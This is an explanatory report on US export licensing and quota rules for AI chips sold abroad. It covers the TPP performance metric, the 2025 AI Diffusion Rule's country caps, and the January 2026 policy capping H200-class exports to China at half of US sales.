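# Export quotas and end-user visibility requirements for US AI chips sold abroad

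## How US chip export licensing works

The United States controls exports of the most powerful AI chips. A company can sell these chips freely inside the country, but to ship them to China and a number of other destinations it needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules. Until recently, BIS was very unlikely to approve an application to send the better chips to China. Since January 2026, it has been open to licensing some older AI chips for Chinese buyers, up to a quota. A quota, or cap, is the most chips, or the most computing power, that may go to a country, a group of countries or one buyer. Once some sales are allowed, it also matters much more who ends up with the chips. End-user visibility is the ability of the seller and the government to know who uses exported chips, where and for what.

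The legal basis for chip export licensing is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Export Administration Regulations contain the detailed rules. These rules can require a license for an export from the United States to another country, a reexport from one foreign country to another, or an in-country transfer, which is a change of user or use within a single foreign country. American rules therefore still apply to a chip years after it has left the United States.

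Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, with AI chips mainly under entry 3A090, and sorts countries into groups. The most important group for AI chips is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The chip rules usually name Macau as well. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and people. Sellers need a license to supply them with many goods that others could buy without one.

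### Who applies and who decides

The applicant is whoever has the authority to determine and control the export. For AI chips, that is typically the chip designer or the company shipping the finished servers. The applicant files electronically and describes the goods, every party to the sale and the intended use.

BIS decides license applications, but the Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any of them under *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the part of BIS's regulations that governs the procedure. Defense and State have the most reason to review applications for AI chips, because BIS controls these chips partly on grounds of "regional stability", which both departments handle. BIS has nine days from registering an application to approve it, signal a denial, send it back or refer it to the other departments. Those departments then have 30 days to recommend approval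 or denial, with reasons. A department that sends no recommendation in that time counts as having no objection.

If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee, whose chair decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the president. The regulations allow 90 days for the whole process, but several kinds of delay don't count toward that limit, so the wait can be much longer. One is the pre-license check, in which US officials try to establish that the recipient exists, is reliable and matches the application. If the buyer or its government prevents the check, BIS also considers that when deciding on the application.

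If BIS intends to refuse an application, the applicant has 20 days to respond and can later appeal. A license covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and its conditions can narrow it further. The applicant must tell the consignees and end users which conditions bind them. BIS can revoke the license without notice, and the license is void from the day of issue if the applicant lied or concealed a material fact. This system depends heavily on the applicant describing its customers accurately, but the applicant may not know them very well.

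Officials judge each application under a "license review policy", and the two that matter for AI chips are the presumption of denial and case-by-case review. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. In case-by-case review, they weigh the particular sale without a default answer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS clarified in October 2023 that a presumption of denial still leaves room for approval. Case-by-case review does not guarantee approval, but in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, expect BIS to approve at least some applications under it, depending on who the exporter, the customer and the end users are.

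The review policy also affects whether companies apply. In January 2026, BIS moved H200-class chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) estimated that the change would bring about 100 more applications a year. The number of refusals therefore leaves out much of the effect of a presumption of denial, because companies that are deterred don't apply.

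### The parties to a sale

Suppose a start-up in Shanghai trains a model on American chips in Malaysia. A *chip designer* such as Nvidia or AMD designed the chips, and a contract factory, most likely in Taiwan, made them. A *server maker* installed several in each server. A *distributor* stocked the servers and sold them to a *purchaser*, say a leasing company in Singapore, which had them delivered to the *ultimate consignee*, the operator of the Malaysian data center. A cloud company runs the servers there and is the *end user*. The start-up is a *remote user* because it rents time on the chips over a network without possessing them.

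Real sales often involve fewer parties than this. A large cloud company may be the purchaser, consignee and end user at once, which the definitions BIS gives applicants allow. Under those definitions, a freight forwarder or other go-between cannot be listed as the ultimate consignee or end user. It is an intermediate consignee, which takes possession of the goods only to pass them on.

BIS defines the end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item. Someone who logs in to use a chip remotely from Shanghai never receives it, so they don't fit this definition well. For H200-class chips, BIS therefore requires applicants to supply a separate list of remote users with ties to China and certain other countries.

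Chip designers normally deal with the top of this chain. Nvidia's annual reports distinguish direct customers, mostly server makers, distributors and similar firms, from the indirect customers who buy through them. Many of the companies that run the chips are indirect customers, though some big cloud firms buy straight from the designer. When chips are sold indirectly, the designer knows only what a server maker or distributor has passed on about the end user, and it may know nothing about the remote user. Sellers must follow up "red flags", but the Congressional Research Service notes that much of their liability depends on what they knew, which limits their responsibility for uses they didn't know about.

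### Total processing performance

To control chips by power, BIS needs a single number for power. It introduced one in October 2023, in the rule printed as the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The number is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, and these steps make up most of a neural network's computation. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the "trillions of operations per second" on the data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers involved. Most AI chips can work at several bit lengths, and the highest result counts.

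Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, a specification page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Multiplying that by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of about 15,832. At 16 bits, the chip runs half as fast but the bit length doubles, so the TPP is the same.

NVIDIA's own page lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H200, exactly double the ordinary, "dense" rate used to calculate TPP. The higher figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips calculations where a set share of the values are zero. Using it would give a TPP of 3,958 × 8 = 31,664 and wrongly exclude the H200 from the January 2026 rule, which admits only chips with a TPP below 21,000.

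The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, so one B200 counts for roughly 2.3 H200s. Nvidia rates its DGX B200 server, which holds eight of these chips, at 72,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. That is 9,000 trillion per chip, or 4,500 trillion without sparsity, which gives the TPP of about 36,000.

TPP can be added up across a shipment, so it is useful for quotas as well as thresholds. The regulations, as republished by CustomsMobile in August 2026, require applicants to state the combined TPP of the chips in each item they want to export. A thousand H200s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million.

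TPP does not account for memory, which matters a great deal when a finished model is answering users because the processor often has to wait for data. The H200 has the same TPP as the older H100, but SemiAnalysis puts its memory at 76% larger and its memory bandwidth (the speed at which data moves between memory and processor) at 43% higher. BIS's January 2026 rule now sets a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second alongside the TPP limit. The H200 falls below that bandwidth limit, at 4,800 gigabytes per second.

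### Why sell older chips in limited numbers

In the 2026 export debate, "previous-generation" covers Nvidia's Hopper-generation H20 and H200 and AMD's MI325X, but not Blackwell or later chips. The legal line is the pair of numbers just given. On AMD's published figures, the MI325X has a TPP of roughly 20,900, barely under the limit, so BIS seems to have drawn the line with particular products in mind.

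Chips in the older group differ widely. The H20 is a chip that Nvidia deliberately weakened after successive BIS controls. When BIS controlled the A100 and H100 in October 2022, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China by slowing the links between chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for one of its language models. BIS controlled those two chips a year later, and Nvidia then made the H20, which has fewer processor cores but fast memory. The H200, by contrast, is a full-strength chip. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), it was Nvidia's second-best AI chip when President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would let the company sell it to China in exchange for a payment to the government.

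Licensing is a middle course between banning AI chip sales to China and allowing them freely. Critics of a ban argue that it would shield Chinese chipmakers from American competition at home, cost US firms revenue and encourage China to build its own chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, made the commercial argument in a BIS press release, saying that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The argument against unrestricted sales is that China's own industry cannot yet make enough good chips, and American ones would fill the gap.

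Allowing sales of older chips up to a cap is an attempt to gain some revenue and make buyers somewhat dependent on US chips while preserving the US lead. Limiting chip quality without limiting quantity would achieve rather little, because a developer that can't get Blackwell chips can make up much of the difference with more H200s, though this takes more electricity and engineering. Even with a cap, the amounts can be large. The think tank CNAS (2026) calculated that under the January rule China could acquire computing power equal to nearly 900,000 H200s.

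The less certain half of the bargain is dependence, because the Chinese government seems unlikely to let its companies become dependent on US chips. Chinese policy already aimed at self-reliance in chips before the controls tightened. After BIS approved the H20 in summer 2025, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another chip Nvidia had designed for China.

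### Three forms of diversion

Diversion means moving exported chips to a place, user or use that the license or the rules do not allow. People use the word for three different things.

*Physical smuggling* is the simplest way to evade the controls. A buyer orders servers for a country where they are permitted, and someone then ships them to China, often with false paperwork. An inspector who visits the declared address will not find them.

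In a *purchase through a foreign subsidiary*, the chips stay where the paperwork says they are. For example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore might buy chips for a data center outside China. Under BIS's headquarters test, a company counts as Chinese, wherever it operates, if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Selling to the subsidiary without a license therefore breaks the rules even if the servers never leave that data center. Inspecting the site won't reveal the violation, so someone has to find out who owns the buyer.

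In *remote rental*, a Chinese company pays to use chips over a network, and the chips belong to a legitimate data center in a permitted country, with no false destination or disguised owner. Whether this counts as "diversion" is disputed, because it was largely lawful for years. In 2025 the Congressional Research Service still listed "third-party computing" among the parts of the supply chain open to China. In early 2026 Congress was still discussing whether to restrict it, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a primer from the policy institute IST. BIS introduced a general license requirement only in November 2026, for chips in data centers that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China.

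John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed that rule as closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Using a loophole is not a violation, but BIS went further in the text of the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) warns clients that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects of this kind. BIS also gave data centers already serving such customers 90 days to obtain a license, which is hard to reconcile with any suggestion that they had all been breaking the law.

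It is safer to call earlier rentals "diversion" only where a specific rule or license condition forbade them. One such condition, from January 2026, requires a data center that receives H200-class chips in China under license to keep unauthorized remote users off them. Estimates of "diverted" computing that include all rental by Chinese companies use a broader definition.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

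The controls began in October 2022 with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In October 2023 BIS introduced TPP and extended the license requirement to chips designed to fall just under the old limits. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with country caps. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and never enforced it. It also required a license for the H20 that spring, then approved sales in the summer. Case-by-case review for H200-class chips followed on January 15, 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It introduced the license requirement for remote access and formally removed the Diffusion Rule. It also uses "Super Intelligence",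 or "SI", where earlier documents used "AI", because an executive order changed the term, so "advanced SI semiconductors" are advanced AI chips.

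## How a quota is counted, and the country caps of 2025

To set a chip quota, officials have to decide what to count, whose purchases to add together, over what period, who keeps the count, and whether the limit is a fixed amount or a share of something else. These choices can affect a buyer's computing power as much as the stated limit does.

### Chips or computing power

A quota in chips is easy to check against an invoice, but it counts strong and weak chips the same. A quota in TPP accounts for the difference. If officials wanted to let a country import the equivalent of 10,000 H200s, they could set the limit at 10,000 chips or at about 158 million TPP (10,000 × 15,832). The two caps would be identical as long as buyers ordered only H200s.

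Now the buyers switch to B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each. Under the chip cap they can still import 10,000, with a combined TPP of 360 million, so they get 2.3 times as much computing power. Under the TPP cap they can import only about 4,400 B200s, and their total computing power stays the same.

A cap on the number of chips therefore allows more computing power with each new generation, unless the rule also limits the performance of each chip. The January 2026 rule sets such a limit for China, a TPP of 21,000, so a buyer who moves from H200s to the strongest chips allowed gains at most about a third more performance per chip.

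A TPP cap still misses improvements in memory, so a buyer can replace H100s with H200s without using up any more of the quota.

### Holder, period and base

A quota can be set for each country, seller or buyer. A country quota fits the way BIS already sorts destinations, but it doesn't determine which companies in the country get the chips. If BIS approves orders as they arrive, one early order can use up most of the quota. A seller quota is simple to run because only a few companies design these chips, but a single customer could take a seller's whole quota. A buyer quota, such as the 75,000-chip limit for each Chinese customer reported in 2026, stops any one company from building up too much computing power. But it doesn't limit total exports unless officials also limit the number of buyers, and a buyer may get around it by ordering through several companies.

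A yearly quota controls how fast chips arrive, while a multi-year quota lets buyers use the whole allowance at the start. Officials can limit either shipments or the installed base, meaning the chips in the country at any one time. Under an installed-base limit, chips that break or leave the country make room for new ones, but someone has to track which chips are still there.

A fixed limit is predictable, but it shrinks over time relative to the largest AI clusters. A percentage limit rises and falls with its base. For example, the January 2026 rule caps exports of older chips to China at half of US sales, so the cap rises when Americans buy more.

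Nobody is ideally placed to count the chips sold under a quota. BIS can easily add up the licenses it has issued, but a license doesn't show that the chips arrived. A seller knows what it has delivered, but not what its competitors have delivered to the same customer. The customer knows the total but has the most reason to understate it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security used almost all of these options at once in its AI Diffusion Rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It never enforced the rule, but the text is still the most detailed example of an American chip quota system.

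Earlier controls were meant to keep even small numbers of advanced chips out of China and other countries of concern. In January 2025 BIS also wanted to control where in the rest of the world companies could build clusters large enough to train the most advanced AI models, so it required a license to export powerful AI chips to any country, with some exceptions. The requirement covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if they also had a high "performance density", which is roughly TPP divided by chip area. Weaker chips did not count toward the caps.

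The rule sorted countries into three groups. Lawyers soon called them tiers, as Perkins Coie does in its summary, but BIS only listed the countries.

The top tier was the United States and 18 allies and partners. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were included: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies in the top tier could generally buy chips without a license or a cap if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The exemption did not cover a local branch of a company whose ultimate parent was headquartered outside the top tier.

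The bottom tier was Country Group D:5 and Macau, where the presumption of denial remained. The middle tier was all other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

The rule had four main quotas. The H100 figures below divide each TPP limit by the H100's TPP of about 15,800.

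| Quota | Holder | Limit | Period | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country allocation | Each middle-tier country | 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) | 2025 to 2027 in total | Licenses issued by BIS |
| Small-order exception | Each ultimate consignee | 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) | Each calendar year | The consignee's certificate |
| National data center authorization | Each approved company, in each approved country | 633 million TPP, rising to 5,064 million (about 40,000 to 320,000 H100s) | Installed base, rising by quarter until 2027 | The company's reports |
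| Universal data center authorization | Each approved company | Percentages of its total computing power | Continuous | The company's reports |

### The country allocation

For buyers from middle-tier countries, BIS would presume approval until it had licensed 790 million TPP to the country, and then follow a policy of denial. Every middle-tier country had the same allocation, so India's was no larger than Iceland's. A government could get up to twice as much by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. The rule's list of countries that had done so was empty at publication.

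BIS described the allocation as an installed base, so chips that failed, got lost or left the country would no longer count. But it planned to track how much of the allocation had been used by adding up the TPP it had licensed since the start of 2025, and licenses don't show which chips have broken. The rule gave only approved data center companies a way to report such losses.

The text was also inconsistent about the counting period. The regulation itself made the count cumulative, but in one passage of the introduction BIS wrote that it would total the licenses for "a given calendar year", which would have allowed three times as much by the end of 2027.

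Counting licenses also lets a company use up the quota with orders it never completes. BIS therefore required a purchase order with each application and would normally license only the quantity on it. The license would last one year instead of the usual four. BIS also promised to publish running totals so sellers could see how much of a country's allocation remained.

A country could receive more than the 790 million TPP cap, because the cap excluded small orders, chips for approved data centers, and chips that private companies held for manufacturing or storage before sending them on.

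### Splitting orders under the small-order exception

BIS created the small-order exception for buyers who were not trying to develop the most advanced models. A buyer outside the bottom tier could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license.

The obvious way to abuse this allowance was to split a large order among subsidiaries. A company that wanted 17,000 H100s could have set up ten and had each buy 1,700. Thirty companies in one country using their full allowances would have received 807 million TPP in a single year, more than the country's whole allocation for three years.

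BIS tried to prevent this mainly through its definition of the buyer. For this exception, the regulation defined the ultimate consignee as the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so all ten subsidiaries would share one allowance. The introduction to the rule used a looser definition, "the entity that has ownership over the items", which might have let each subsidiary claim its own allowance.

The limit covered shipments from all exporters and through all intermediaries, so a buyer could not exceed it by using several sellers. Exporters had to ship directly to the consignee, without distributors, and the exception did not allow a later transfer to another user in the same country.

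The exporter also had to obtain a certificate from the consignee and send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipment. It had to notify BIS in advance of any shipment of about 3.2 million TPP or more (roughly 200 H100s). The consignee had to tell BIS when it reached the annual limit.

These measures dealt well with openly owned subsidiaries, but less well with companies that hid their connection. If a buyer had recruited ten firms with different owners on paper, each would have had its own allowance. The firms could also have kept the chips and rented the computing power to the same customer. An exporter would have had little chance of noticing, because it could not see other exporters' sales. BIS would have received all the certificates, but would have needed to investigate ownership to find the link.

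The certificate had a gap. According to the introduction, the consignee would confirm that the new order did not take it over the limit, but under the regulation's wording it had to confirm only that it had not already received 26.9 million TPP. A company just below the limit could truthfully sign and then place another large order, although that order would still have broken the rule. Buyers could also avoid the advance notices by keeping each shipment under 3.2 million TPP, and nine such shipments would be enough to use the full allowance.

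If the owner of leased chips had its headquarters in the top tier, it could count the chips toward the limit of the company operating them. This made sense for a leasing company with many unrelated customers, but it made the count depend on the operators being truly separate.

Anthropic supported the rule overall but argued in its April 2025 comments that smugglers could exploit the small-order exception, and it asked BIS to lower the limit. A lower limit would have made splitting orders more expensive, since a smuggler would need more companies, but it would also have required more universities and small businesses to apply for licenses.

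### Allowances for approved data centers

Companies that BIS had vetted as "validated end users" could obtain much larger quantities. They had to meet security standards, screen their staff, avoid ties to the militaries of China and other bottom-tier countries, and report their chip inventories twice a year.

Companies from the top tier could apply for a *universal* authorization, which let them build data centers anywhere outside the bottom tier. They could place no more than 25% of their total AI computing power, counting what their parents and subsidiaries owned, outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that tier. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

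For example, an American cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s could place up to 500,000 abroad. Up to 250,000 of those could be in middle-tier countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them. The company could therefore install more in one country than that country's entire default allocation. To place all 250,000, it would have to spread them over at least four middle-tier countries.

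Percentage caps suit growing companies, because each new data center at home allows some expansion abroad. They also favor the largest companies, since a firm with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s could place only 700 in any one middle-tier country under this authorization.

The *national* authorization was also open to companies from the middle tier, but it covered one country at a time. Its limit was a set amount that rose each quarter, reaching about 1.58 billion TPP at the end of 2025, 4.27 billion at the end of 2026, and a final 5.06 billion in 2027. BIS chose these figures to keep each company about 12 months, or one chip generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

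Several companies could hold national authorizations in the same country, each with its own limit. Five of them together could have had the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s there by 2027, compared with a default allocation of 50,000 for the country. The default allocation therefore mostly limited buyers that had not been vetted, and BIS said it hoped this would encourage them to apply.

### Objections to the caps

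Nvidia said the rule would harm innovation and economic growth worldwide, and it disputed that the controls would improve security. Microsoft was willing to accept the security requirements but asked the Trump administration in February 2025 to drop the quantity limits on middle-tier countries. It argued that the limits would make customers there doubt whether they could rely on American supply and turn to China.

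The European Commission objected to the division of the EU, arguing that European buyers were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The division was also awkward in practice, because the EU is a single market and a company in Poland faced limits that its competitor in Germany did not.

BIS defended the rule first as a response to evasion, citing public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without license requirements. It said a worldwide requirement would let officials see where chips were going and who was using them. BIS also argued that the rule left most trade alone, since small orders needed no license and trusted companies could get large quantities through the data center authorizations.

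That answers the complaint that middle-tier countries would get too few chips, but only if the authorizations worked. A national authorization required an arrangement between the US and host governments, which takes time to negotiate. Until one was in place, the default allocation would have constrained local companies, even in countries with little diversion.

The risk of driving customers to China is harder to judge. It depends on whether Chinese companies could supply enough good chips, which seemed unlikely in 2025 because they could not meet demand at home. A country planning for the next decade might still have wanted a second supplier. Because BIS never enforced the caps, there is no evidence of how buyers would have responded.

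### Withdrawal of the rule

The rule took legal effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15. On May 13, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, replace it later and tell its officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The department said, much as critics had, that the rule would burden companies and harm diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

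The text then stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. GAO answered in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury explains that GAO considered it too early to review the planned rescission, but found that the instruction not to enforce the rule counted as a rule.

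BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the exception for manufacturing and storage and the worldwide reach of US controls over chips made abroad with American technology. BIS also still uses TPP to set limits on quantity, including the 12 million TPP threshold in the new rule on remote access.

### Volumes agreed with single governments

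After abandoning the worldwide caps, the Trump administration negotiated with individual governments. The largest agreements were with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, both of which had been in the middle tier.

Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati technology company, and the rest to American companies building data centers there. If the chips were all B200s, each year's imports would have a combined TPP of 18 billion, nearly 23 times the Diffusion Rule's three-year allocation for the country. The rule's data center authorizations are a fairer comparison, because they would also have allowed American companies to build on a large scale in the UAE.

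The first approvals for local companies were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Even at the lower TPP of the B200, another Blackwell chip, 35,000 chips total 1.26 billion TPP, about 1.6 times the old allocation for a whole country.

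These volumes are difficult to compare because officials and companies don't use a common unit. Microsoft, for example, said in November 2025 that new licenses let it ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s to the UAE. The A100 is much older than Blackwell chips and has a TPP of about 5,000, so Microsoft's total was about 300 million TPP, less than that of 35,000 Blackwell chips.

Negotiating volumes lets officials adjust the quantity to the customer, the security of the site and whatever the other government offers in return, and change the terms without rewriting a regulation. But other buyers cannot tell in advance how much they can buy. The Diffusion Rule was complex, but it gave companies a three-year schedule.

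BIS drafted another general rule, sent it to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The stated aim was a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology abroad. BIS did not publish the draft, so it is unclear whether its requirements varied with order size.

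## The cap on older chips for China at half of US sales

The January 2026 rule caps exports of each chip model to China at half the computing power that sellers have shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The exporter must also certify that the chips are below a performance ceiling, that selling them to China will not delay American orders or use up factory capacity that American customers need, and that an independent US laboratory will test them before export.

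An applicant that meets these conditions gets case-by-case review. If the applicant neither files the certificates nor commits to file them before export, BIS applies the presumption of denial. The administration can change the rule or approve exports above the cap at any time, so CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) treats the rule as a statement of current policy, not a hard constraint. Morrison Foerster's list of the main revisions BIS made in November 2026 includes no change to the quantity conditions.

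### Which chips and sales qualify

A chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth total includes memory both inside and outside the chip's package, so a designer can't get under the limit by moving memory elsewhere on the board. Applicants must also report how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, how much memory its package holds and how much power it draws, but the rule sets no limits on these.

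The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* puts the new performance ceiling at 13 times the level BIS previously permitted. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to the council's *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

In its summary of the rule, BIS limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule. The regulation itself doesn't repeat that condition, but the cap partly has the same effect, because a chip designed only for China has no US sales and its cap would therefore be zero. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* concludes that this effectively rules out special models for the Chinese market, like those Nvidia made in response to the earlier controls.

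The policy covers only exports from the United States to end users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for its data center in Malaysia, the presumption of denial still applies. The Council on Foreign Relations sees both a benefit and a drawback in this limit. Chinese companies can't use the chips to compete with American cloud providers abroad, but every chip sold under the policy ends up inside China, where it can be used to train models and for sensitive purposes.

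### American orders and factory capacity

The applicant must certify that the United States has enough supply that the exports will not delay "any existing or new orders" from US customers, allowing for normal lead times. This covers all the applicant's advanced chips, so Nvidia would have to consider delays to its Blackwell chips and even its gaming chips. The applicant must also certify that production for China will not take capacity at foundries (factories that make chips under contract) that would otherwise be used to make similar or better chips for users in the United States.

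Both certificates protect only chips for use in the United States. An American company waiting for chips for its data center in Norway gets no protection, and neither do customers in allied countries.

BIS did not explain how to judge whether an export takes supply away from Americans. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress, proposed a method whose results differ for chips in stock and chips not yet made.

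Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and few customers seemed to want them. Recorded sales of Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) outside China fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the fourth quarter of 2025. Little public evidence therefore suggested that selling the stock to China would delay anyone's order. But Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 per chip, while US online prices were around $30,000 to $34,000. If even one American customer wanted H200s at the Chinese price and couldn't get them, the export would fail the institute's test. Large customers negotiate prices privately, so only Nvidia and its customers know whether such a buyer exists.

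There is strong evidence that making new H200s for China conflicts with supplying US customers. The H200 competes with newer chips for production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes nearly all leading AI chips, as well as for high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins memory to the processor. Suppliers had little or no spare capacity in any of these for 2026. In March, Nvidia reportedly moved capacity from H200s to its new Vera Rubin chips to meet US demand, which suggests that the same capacity could serve Chinese or US customers. The Institute for Progress concluded that the roughly 250,000 H200s Nvidia had made for China early in the year had probably displaced chips for US customers.

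The institute also estimated the loss from memory alone. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a B200 uses eight of the same type, so the 600,000 stacks in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. Those B200s would have a combined TPP of about 2.7 billion, against 1.58 billion for the H200s, so the United States would lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. This is an upper bound, because it assumes that memory makers cannot increase output at all and that Nvidia would put every freed stack into a B200 for an American customer.

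Taken literally, the foundry certificate requirement would limit exports mostly to chips already in stock. The Council on Foreign Relations expects that applying the rule faithfully would block most or all exports.

Much therefore depends on how closely BIS checks the certificates. It promised to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of them, but *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that it has no reliable way to do so. American customers have a reason to complain to BIS when their orders are late, but foundries have no reason to report how they divide their capacity. BIS could ask TSMC and the memory makers directly, as the Institute for Progress recommends, though this would take time. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter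 said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressured staff to speed up H200 approvals. This makes a long inquiry into foundry order books seem unlikely, though it doesn't prove that staff skipped any checks.

### Testing and the 25 percent payment

Before each shipment, a laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the license application states. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a sample from each batch if it chooses the sample itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), a press release, mentions testing for "performance and security", but the regulation requires only a check of technical capabilities. That check would catch a seller who tried to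 pass off a stronger chip as an H200, but it can't show who will use the chip.

The requirement also routes the chips through the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but a direct shipment from there to China would still face a presumption of denial. To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to bring the chips into the United States, have them tested and then ship them to China.

On January 14, 2026, the day after BIS released the rule, President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the two narrow performance bands the tariff covers. One band, a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with a memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, includes the H200, and the other includes AMD's MI325X. Chips for US data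 centers, research, start-ups, the public sector and several other domestic uses are exempt, so the tariff applies mostly to chips that will be re-exported.

Nvidia would pay a 25 percent tariff, or $6,750, on an H200 imported at the reported Chinese price of $27,000. On 900,000 chips, this would raise about $6.1 billion. IAPS puts the maximum at about $6.75 billion, which matches the same number of chips at $30,000 each, and compares it with federal tax revenue of about $5.23 trillion in 2025. The payment would have increased that revenue by 0.13 percent.

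The arrangement is legally awkward because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for processing or considering license applications. Trump had announced the payment as 25 percent of the revenue from H200 sales to China, which sounds a lot like an export tax or a license fee. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the tariff may be a way to collect the money without breaking the ban on license fees. CNAS similarly sees routing the chips through a US laboratory as a possible way around the constitutional ban on export taxes.

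The tariff is formally an import tax. The importer owes it when the chips enter the country, whether they then go to China or to another foreign customer. The objection is that the chips enter only because the export policy requires it, and that the tariff largely spares chips that stay. A court that looked at the substance could well find that it is an export tax. IAPS doubts that the arrangement would survive legal scrutiny, but notes that the obvious challengers, Nvidia and AMD, benefit from it and are unlikely to sue. Even if someone sued and won, the sales could continue without the payment because the licensing rule is a separate measure.

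### How the cap is counted

The cap is measured in total processing performance (TPP), because the regulation, which is the binding text, compares "aggregate TPP". Mayer Brown and ArentFox Schiff both describe the cap in those terms. In its introduction to the rule, however, BIS wrote that total shipments of "the product" to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total product shipped to customers for use in the United States. That sounds like a count of chips, and the Council on Foreign Relations reads it that way.

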